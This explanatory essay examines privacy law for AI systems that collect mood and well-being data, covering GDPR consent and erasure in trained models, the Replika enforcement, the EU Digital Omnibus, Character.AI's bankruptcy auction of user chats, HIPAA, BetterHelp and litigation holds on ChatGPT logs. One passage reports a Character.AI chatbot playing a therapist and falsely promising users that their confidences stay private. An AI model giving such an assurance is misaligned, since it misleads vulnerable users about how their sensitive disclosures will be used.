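Before it starts processing the data, the company must write a data protection impact assessment, which Article 35 requires for any large-scale use of special category data. In it, the company must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to users and how it will address them. Regulators have published nine warning signs and say that two are usually enough to require an assessment. The hypothetical assistant shows at least six: it scores people, uses sensitive data, works on a large scale, combines datasets, includes vulnerable people and applies new technology.

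If serious risks remain despite the protective measures, the company must consult the regulator, which has eight weeks to respond and can take six more. In the assessment, the company must explain in writing why it rejected less intrusive designs. But it doesn't have to publish the assessment, so users and outside researchers can rarely judge the explanation.

### What withdrawing consent does to a trained model

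Anna can withdraw her consent at any time, and the company must make withdrawing it as easy as giving it. If she withdraws it in June, after the company has trained a model on her winter conversations, the company must stop using her records, and it must erase them unless it has another legal ground for keeping them. It normally has one month to respond to her request. Her withdrawal doesn't make the earlier training unlawful, because the company had her permission at the time.

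The GDPR doesn't mention trained models, so its application to a model depends on whether the model contains personal data about a user. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board rejects the idea that a model is always anonymous because it consists only of numbers. Euronews reported that for a model to be anonymous, the likelihood of identifying people through it must be "insignificant". The opinion applies this standard both to extracting data directly from the model and to obtaining it, even accidentally, by asking the model questions.

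A company can support a claim of anonymity by attacking its own model. The opinion suggests checking whether an attacker could make the model repeat training text, reconstruct the data or tell whether a particular person's records were used. Google's memorisation test of VaultGemma checks only whether the model repeats training text. Differential privacy can strengthen the claim if the guarantee applies to each user and the privacy budget is small.

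If the model is anonymous, the company can keep using it after Anna leaves. If it isn't, her right to erasure may extend to the model. The company could retrain it without her data or try machine unlearning, which adjusts a finished model to remove the influence of certain records. Unlearning is cheaper, but verifying that it has worked is difficult.

Retraining the model for each withdrawal is impractical when there are many participants. If 100,000 people take part and 1% withdraw each month, about 33 leave every day. A company that releases a new version every three months could exclude their data from the next one, but some people would wait much longer than the month the GDPR usually allows. European courts have not settled whether that delay is acceptable.

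The design described earlier, in which only a small value model learns from people's histories and the assistant trains on simulated conversations, would reduce the problem. When someone withdraws, the developer can retrain the small model with relatively little computation. The large assistant would never have processed Anna's words, so the developer could more credibly claim that it contains nothing about her, though the assistant would still reflect what the developer had learned from her.

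Invalid consent has worse consequences. If a regulator finds that the company never had a lawful basis, Opinion 28/2024 allows it to fine the company, order it to erase the training data or, in serious cases, order it to erase the model. However, the board accepts that if the company makes the model anonymous after unlawful training, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's later use. The regulator could still fine the company for the training. This follows from the law covering only personal data, but it gives companies an incentive to train before establishing a lawful basis and later argue that the model is anonymous.

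In a simple evaluation, by contrast, the company can't find and remove Anna's contribution once it has merged her score into an average and deleted the original. The company should tell her this before she answers.

### Italy's case against Replika

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company that makes the chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. Replika offers users a virtual friend, and Luka advertised it as a way to track and improve their mood and cope with stress and anxiety. The authority was concerned that an app that influences people's moods could harm children and emotionally fragile adults, and it found that nothing prevented children from signing up.

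The authority suspended the block in June 2023, subject to conditions. In its final decision, adopted in April 2025 and announced the following month, it fined Luka €5 million. It found that, as of February 2023, Luka had not identified a lawful basis for the different things it did with users' data, its privacy policy was inadequate, and it had no means of checking users' ages even though it claimed to exclude minors. The age checks Luka added later still had flaws. Luka could challenge the decision in court, but it is unclear whether it did.

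The fine was for breaching basic duties, not Article 9. A company can meet all of those duties and still have no valid Article 9 exception for using mood reports, so the decision doesn't establish whether a carefully designed well-being mode would be lawful. The authority opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model behind Replika, including what data it used and on what legal basis. That investigation is more relevant to a well-being objective than the fine is.

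Enforcement can also be slow. The authority blocked the app within days of opening its case but took more than two years to reach a final decision, long enough for a company to train several generations of an assistant.

### The pending reform and its exception for stray data

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which included a new article on AI and legitimate interest. The EU's data protection bodies said in February 2026 that the article was unnecessary, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. Member states opposed it too in April, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, nevertheless adopted it as Article 88bis in its negotiating position of 21 October 2026 (ST 14756/2026).

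Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that Article 88bis would let companies rely on legitimate interest, rather than consent, to process personal data when they develop or operate AI. They would still have to weigh their interests against users' and respect the right to object. Many companies already train on this basis, and Article 88bis would give them firmer legal ground.

Sensitive data would get a narrower exception. According to Cornelißen, training data may contain it only incidentally and as a residue, and companies may not collect it deliberately. A company that finds such data must erase it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's replies and away from third parties.

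The Council of the EU's May draft contains an earlier version of this exception and explains its limits in more detail. It requires companies to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data in the first place. The exception does not apply if a company needs the sensitive data for its purpose, nor does it cover sensitive data that users type into an AI system as prompts. Here is how those limits would apply to four kinds of data:

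| Data | Did the company seek it? | Would the May draft's exception cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stranger's blog post about depression, swept up with other web text | No | Probably, if the company tried to filter out such material and erases what it finds |
| A migraine that a user mentions while asking for help with code | No | No, because it arrived in a prompt |
| Anna's weekly answer about her mood | Yes | No |
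| A model's estimate of Anna's distress | Yes | No |

Deliberate well-being measurement fails almost every part of this test. The company asks for the mood reports, it can't train on outcomes without them, and the duty to erase sensitive data would make it delete the labels it wants the model to learn from. Even if the final law dropped the sentence about prompts, answers to a weekly mood question would still be neither incidental nor residual.

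A company might ask only about life satisfaction, or whether Anna regrets a decision, and argue that these aren't questions about health. That could be a good argument for an anonymous survey, but it is much weaker once the company links her answers to her conversations, because the court rulings cover what the combination reveals. Under the May draft, a company that needs sensitive data would still have to rely on the existing exceptions, mainly those for explicit consent and research.

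The EU has also recently amended its AI Act to let companies use special category data to detect and correct bias where this is "strictly necessary", according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. A company could perhaps use this exception to check whether its assistant gives worse advice to people with depression, but could not use it to train the assistant for well-being in general.

The Council also wants to clarify when pseudonymised, or coded, data stops being personal. Cornelißen reports that under a new Article 25a, such data would not count as personal for an outside recipient who can't identify anyone from it. A university that received only coded mood scores from an AI company might fall outside the GDPR, as long as it wasn't working on the company's behalf. The GDPR would still apply to the company, because it holds the key that links the scores to users. Full conversations would usually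 still count as personal data because they contain identifying details.

As a side effect, the reform could make it easier for companies to optimise assistants for approval than for well-being. A company could train on a thumbs-up for a coding answer without consent, because such feedback is rarely sensitive, but it would need explicit consent to train on a mood report. The stricter rule is justified because a mood report reveals more, but it gives companies another reason to use approval as a proxy for well-being.

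### The arguments over the reform

Irish ministers made the Council's case because Ireland held the Council presidency. In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White quotes Thomas Byrne as saying the changes would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". Helen McEntee said they would make it easier to do business across Europe while maintaining high standards of privacy. There is also a good legal argument for some exception. If one stray sentence about a stranger's illness can make a whole dataset unlawful, companies that try to comply will be at a disadvantage to those that ignore the problem.

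At least one government doubted that the exception would help much. In written comments the Council of the EU (2026) collected in June, it questioned whether the proposal as a whole still simplified anything and said it found the direction increasingly hard to support.

The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the Council's position a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that the new article would make almost any use of personal data in the context of AI lawful, including the use of decades-old messages and data about people who were never a company's customers. It also dismisses the article's safeguards, because the right to object and the duty to take protective measures already apply to all such processing. Max Schrems, the lawyer who founded noyb, says the change mainly benefits large American companies with huge stores of old data.

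noyb is right that people who wrote messages years ago had no reason to expect this use, and that a right to object is worth little to someone who doesn't know which companies have their data. Its claim that AI training would become automatically lawful is too strong, at least if Cornelißen is right that the balancing test remains. A great deal would depend on how strictly regulators applied that test. For Anna's mood reports, the separate rule on sensitive data matters more, and it would still require her consent.

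noyb writes that the Council approved the text with German support, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against it with Austria and Estonia. Rudl's account is more convincing because it names all three opponents and cites government sources for Germany's reasons. It also fits with earlier events. APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026) confirms that Austria had rejected the compromise two weeks before the vote, and according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*, Germany had led a group of countries that got the decision postponed in June.

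A country could vote against the text for reasons other than privacy. According to Rudl, Germany wanted a prior study of the reform's effects and thought websites should be able to ask again about cookies after three months instead of four. Cornelißen adds that Germany also considered the protection of trade secrets too weak. Duffy (2026), in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, accuses Germany and Ireland of supporting the technology industry's campaign to weaken data protection. noyb may therefore have been describing Germany's attitude to AI training more than its vote on the whole package, though noyb doesn't make that distinction.

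The European Parliament has not yet adopted its own position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the draft largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on users' rights and automated decisions. Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reports that the political groups were still far apart in early October. Rudl expects Parliament to agree on a position in February 2027. It would then negotiate the final text with the Council and the Commission. The existing GDPR applies until any changes take effect.

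## Character.AI's bankruptcy and the American rules on stored conversations

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. When an American AI company fails, what happens to its users' conversations depends on its privacy policy, some narrower laws and the decisions of a bankruptcy judge. All three now bear on the bankruptcy of Character.AI, the app whose users Zhang and colleagues surveyed about their well-being.

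Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. Character Technologies was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and at least seven families had sued it over suicides or other harm they blamed on its chatbots. In *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it announced that it wanted to sell or license "all or substantially all of its assets".

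Those assets include records much like those a well-being mode would create. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), people told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Character.AI can connect each chat to the user's profile and IP address, and to a risk score if it has flagged that user. A well-being mode that flagged Anna for "increasing distress" would create the same kind of score, and a bankrupt developer could try to sell it.

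### What the chatbots promised and what the policy allowed

Two consumer groups tested how the chatbots answered questions about privacy. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes a chatbot posing as a therapist: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." One of the groups, the Consumer Federation of America (2025), had already complained that Character.AI offered no confidentiality and that its written terms let it use chats for many purposes.

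Probably nobody at the company wrote that promise. A model playing a therapist tends to write what a therapist would say, and therapists promise confidentiality. A developer that asks people about their mood should therefore have its assistant answer privacy questions with fixed text that a lawyer has checked.

The written policy was also unclear. One clause read "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". But Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) quotes another, headed "Business Transfers", under which the company may "disclose certain information" in connection with a sale of its assets.

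The US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, objected to the sale process on 27 October. The Trustee called the second clause ambiguous because it mentioned disclosing personal information but not selling or transferring it. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Trustee also pointed out that the company had updated its policy on 1 July, while it was looking for a buyer. The update probably didn't introduce the clause, though, because *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) found similar wording in a version dated August 2025.

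The wording matters because of section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code. If a company's privacy policy on the day it files for bankruptcy prohibits transferring personal information to unaffiliated parties, the company must either follow the policy when it sells its assets or get the court's approval after a hearing and advice from a consumer privacy ombudsman. These restrictions don't apply if the policy permits the transfer. Character.AI argued that its policy did, though it was willing to accept an ombudsman in the right circumstances.

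This rule protects users only as far as the company promised to, and a company that expects to fail can weaken its promise before it files for bankruptcy. The rule may also miss the most sensitive records, because the Code defines personal information mainly through details that a customer provides, such as a name or an email address. It is unclear how far this definition covers the content of a chat, and even less clear whether it covers a risk score that the company calculated.

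### The ombudsman and the states' objections

Within two days of the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its users' data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of the nine in the template contract that the company filed on 5 November.

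The judge, Brendan Shannon, at first only encouraged the company to accept an ombudsman. The court later ordered the appointment, and on 18 November the Trustee chose Lucy L. Thomson. Thomson's job is to tell the court how a sale would affect users' privacy and how to limit the damage. An ombudsman can't veto a sale. Thomson had less than three weeks before the hearing to examine the sale, which involved millions of people's conversations. The company says it is too short of cash for a much longer process.

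In late November, a larger group of 42 attorneys general objected to the proposed sale. They say it covers more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General, the proposed terms would free the buyer from Character.AI's privacy policy and let it ignore users' deletion requests and resell their data. The attorneys general want any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data and, according to Jones, models trained on that data.

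They argue that bankruptcy doesn't release a company from other laws. Federal law, for example, prohibits companies from sharing personal information about children under 13 without a parent's verified permission. Some states go further. Texas, which did not join the objection, has a law that, according to its attorney general, prohibits digital services from selling any minor's identifying information unless a parent or guardian agrees.

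For a time, users could not find out who might buy their chats. On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before, to make the opening bid. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer confidential because naming it could expose its investment strategy. The judge approved the bidder on the condition that Character.AI reveal the backer, according to Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Users learned a week before the auction that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

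### The auction of 1 December

Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.AI's app, brand, AI models and user data. Disney separately won a licence to some of the company's technology, but not to the app or anyone's chats.

The reported prices look inconsistent because some include only cash. Character.AI put the winning bid at over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration" in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International put the cash part at $24.7 million in *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), which leaves at least $7.3 million in other forms. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, also gives the amount bid by Immersive Holdings, the backup bidder, which would buy the platform if the winning deal fell through.

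| Bid | Cash | Other payment | Includes users' chats? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smirks and Pangs, opening bid | $10 million | Takes over some of the company's liabilities | Yes |
| Smirks and Pangs, winning bid | $24.7 million | At least $7.3 million | Yes, except accounts of under-18s |
| Immersive Holdings, backup bid | $22.5 million | Amount not reported | Yes |
| Disney, licence | $20 million | None reported | No |

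The winning cash bid comes to about $1.18 for each of the 21 million American accounts, and it also covers an app, a brand and several AI models. Zhang and colleagues offered people $20 each to share their Character.AI chats for research, and most refused. The two figures measure different things, but the people who wrote these conversations evidently value their privacy at far more than the bid price.

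Neither sale had court approval as of 5 December 2026. The judge is due to consider them on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete both around the end of the month.

### What the buyer could do with the chats

The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November contained assurances from Character.AI about users' consent, age checks and minors. But Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that these assurances would expire when the sale closed and that the buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after that. The contract also required a court order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". The judge could still refuse to approve the sale on those terms.

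Since the auction, Character.AI has said that it will not transfer the accounts of users under 18, or data associated with them, to the buyer. This concession is real but incomplete. A child who gave a false age may have an adult account. Someone who confided in a chatbot at 16 and is now 19 would presumably count as an adult, although the states specifically object to selling chats that people wrote as minors. Character.AI also didn't say in the announcement whether it will erase the records it keeps.

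The exclusion also does not cover what the models have already learned. Character.AI trains its models on users' conversations, and those models are part of the sale. Jones points to earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, ordered companies to destroy models as well as data. In 2022 it ordered WW International to do so over information that the company's weight-loss programme, Kurbo, had collected from children under 13. The Delaware court could order something similar, though this would destroy much of what the creditors hope to sell.

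Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says the new owner will keep running the app and needs the accounts so that people can still reach their characters and old chats. This is a fair point, because an adult who has talked to the same character for a year may prefer a new owner to losing everything. But the company could ask its users what they want. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that customers should at least have to opt in before their data goes to a buyer. Many would never answer the email, so the business would be worth less to creditors, but people who have forgotten about an old account have not agreed to give its records to a stranger.

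### HIPAA protects the therapist's notes but not the chat

The privacy rule of the 1996 Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers only health insurers, most doctors and clinics, certain businesses that process medical claims, and contractors who handle records for any of them. It therefore keeps less health information confidential than many Americans assume.

Whether HIPAA protects information depends on who holds it, not how sensitive it is. If Anna tells a therapist in Seattle that she lies awake worrying about her partner, HIPAA usually protects the therapist's notes. It doesn't protect the same sentence typed into a general assistant, or the copies of her medical records that she uploads there herself. A hospital that offered an assistant to its patients would have to bring the developer under HIPAA as a contractor, but a well-being mode open to everyone would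 normally fall outside the law.

### BetterHelp and the enforcement of privacy promises

The FTC fills some of this gap because it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including broken promises about privacy. Its best-known case about mental health data, settled in 2023, was against BetterHelp, a company that connects people with therapists online.

BetterHelp had assured people it would keep their information private. According to the FTC, it then gave data such as email addresses and intake questionnaire answers to companies including Facebook and Snapchat, to advertise to former visitors and people like them. It scrambled the email addresses before uploading them, but Facebook could still match them to its own users. Merely being on such a list suggested that someone had looked for therapy. A developer that sent an advertising company a scrambled list of people using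 its well-being mode would expose them in much the same way.

BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million, without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC also banned it from sharing health data for advertising and required it to limit how long it keeps people's data.

The BetterHelp case shows that a promise about how data will be used can have legal force, but the FTC's order came late, three years after the sharing it described ended in 2020. The FTC also argued that sharing health data without express consent was unfair, whatever the company had promised. BetterHelp settled, so no court ruled on that argument. A deception case is simpler but requires a misleading promise, so a developer with vague terms is harder to pursue than one that broke a clear commitment.

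States can bring similar cases. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, Kentucky has accused Character.AI of "retroactively repurposing user data" to train its language model. If that is true, the company had already put users' conversations to a new use well before the bankruptcy.

### Washington State's consent rule

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in 2024, comes closest to protecting health data as European law does. It covers personal information that identifies someone's past, present or future physical or mental health, and expressly includes health information that a company infers from other data. Both Anna's answers about her mood and a value model's estimate of her distress would very likely count.

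A company needs opt-in consent to collect such data for a stated purpose, unless it needs the data to provide something the person asked for. If Anna signed up for weekly check-ins, the developer could collect her answers to run the check-ins, but it would probably need separate consent to train its next assistant on them. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. To sell the data, the company needs a signed authorisation that names the buyer and expires after a year. Anna could also have her data deleted, including from backups.

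People can sue under the Act themselves, which makes it more threatening to companies than a law that only a busy regulator can enforce. They sue through the state's consumer protection law, which requires an injury to their "business or property". Someone who paid for a subscription because of a false promise may be able to show such an injury, but someone who was only humiliated probably can't.

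The Act also makes an exception for bankruptcy, under which a transfer doesn't count as a sale if the buyer takes control of the failed company's assets and complies with the Act. Character.AI's users in Washington would therefore not have to sign anything before their chats were transferred. This is a sensible compromise because it lets a service survive while holding its new owner to the old one's obligations. Most states have no equivalent law.

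### The order that kept deleted chats

A court order may prevent even a solvent, well-intentioned company from deleting chats as promised. In 2025, *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing OpenAI over the use of their articles. They argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete those chats and so destroy evidence. On 13 May, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete.

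OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them, along with "temporary" chats that users expected to disappear. The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most developers who used OpenAI's models in their own products. It did not cover ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu versions, or developers whose contracts guaranteed that OpenAI stored nothing.

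The general duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving those from certain accounts the publishers had identified. In November, Wang ordered it to give the publishers' side a sample of 20 million consumer chats with identifying details removed. A higher-ranking judge, Sidney Stein, upheld that order in January 2026. The sampled chats dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, so they were not the ones the preservation order had saved from deletion.

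OpenAI said that more than 99.99% of those chats had nothing to do with the case. If symptoms and stigmatised conditions were the main subject of 5% of them, as in the histories that Zaman and Hoque examined, the sample would contain about a million such chats. The court limited who could see the chats and what they could use them for, so the disclosure was far more limited than publication. But removing names from a long conversation doesn't always hide who wrote it, and none of these users was involved in the dispute.

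Outcome data would be more exposed to litigation than ordinary chats. How Anna feels in April has little bearing on a copyright case, but her linked record would be directly relevant to a lawsuit claiming that an assistant made its users dependent or depressed. If she withdrew her consent during the case, the court could require the developer to keep the record she wanted erased.

### Protections that don't depend on the promise

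A developer may sincerely promise to use Anna's answers only to improve people's well-being. That promise protects her only while the developer stays solvent, no court orders otherwise and its managers keep the policy. Other protections hold up better, but each has weaknesses:

| Protection | Bankruptcy | Court order | Change of policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early deletion | Leaves only averages to sell | Works for anything already erased | Works for anything already erased |
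| Records on the user's device | The buyer gets the app but not the records | A litigant has to approach each user | An update could start uploading them |
| Independent trustee | The developer can't sell what it doesn't own | The trustee may have to comply | The trustee can refuse a new use |
| Legal privilege | No protection | Strong, unless the user waives it | No protection |

Early deletion is the most dependable safeguard, because nobody can sell or demand a record that no longer exists. It suits evaluation better than training, because training each new version of the assistant would require new histories. An evaluation with a three-month follow-up still requires the developer to keep each linked record for three months, but the total stays small. If 10,000 people join every month, the developer holds about 30,000 linked records at a time, compared with 600,000 if it kept each record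 for five years.

Keeping records on people's devices works well for personalising. On-device training could extend this to a shared model, within the limits that Gboard's experience suggests. But whoever buys a bankrupt company's app can also update it. A new owner could release a version that uploads every stored answer, and most phones would install it overnight. The software should therefore encrypt the records with a key that only the user controls, and ask before sending anything.

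An independent trustee seems the best option for training on linked histories, which is the hardest case. The trustee, a separate organisation with a legal duty to the participants, would hold their records, run the developer's approved analyses, and return only averages or a trained value model. It would be in place from the start, so participants would not have to rely on an ombudsman appointed after the developer had run out of money. If the developer went bankrupt, its creditors could not sell the records because the developer would never have owned them.

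A trustee that relies on the developer for money could fail when the developer does. The developer should therefore pay in advance for the whole study and for deleting the data at the end. The trustee also needs the right to refuse the developer's requests, or it will be independent in name only. It can protect only the copies it holds, so this arrangement makes little difference if the developer keeps the same conversations on its own servers.

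### A privilege for conversations with AI

None of these arrangements stops a court from demanding records that still exist. During the dispute over OpenAI's logs, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an "AI privilege", arguing that talking to an AI should be like talking to a doctor or a lawyer. A legal privilege lets people keep certain conversations out of court. The US Supreme Court recognised one for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), because patients will not speak openly if their therapist may have to repeat what they said. Anna, who may have told only the assistant, will not speak openly to it either if a court may obtain the records.

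A therapist has professional duties to the patient and can lose their licence for breaching them, whereas an AI company may train on the conversation, and its own policy may allow it to share what was said. American courts have not created a general privilege for conversations with AI. In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that attorney–client privilege did not protect documents a criminal defendant had made with Claude, partly because Claude is not a lawyer.

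A broad privilege could also protect the companies more than their users. Families who blame a chatbot for a suicide need the transcripts to prove their case, and OpenAI had an interest in keeping its logs from the publishers. The privilege should belong to the user, or to the family after the user's death, so that they could release the conversation even if the company objected. Even then, it would not restrict a sale like Character.AI's, because a privilege only limits what people have to disclose in legal proceedings.

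American researchers can already get a narrower protection. A certificate of confidentiality, issued by the National Institutes of Health and some other federal agencies, bars researchers from disclosing in legal proceedings any identifiable, sensitive information about a participant who hasn't consented. Federally funded health research generally receives one automatically, and other researchers can apply. A university that compared two versions of an assistant and kept the volunteers' records itself would have a good case for a certificate, much better than that of a company collecting the same answers to train its next product.
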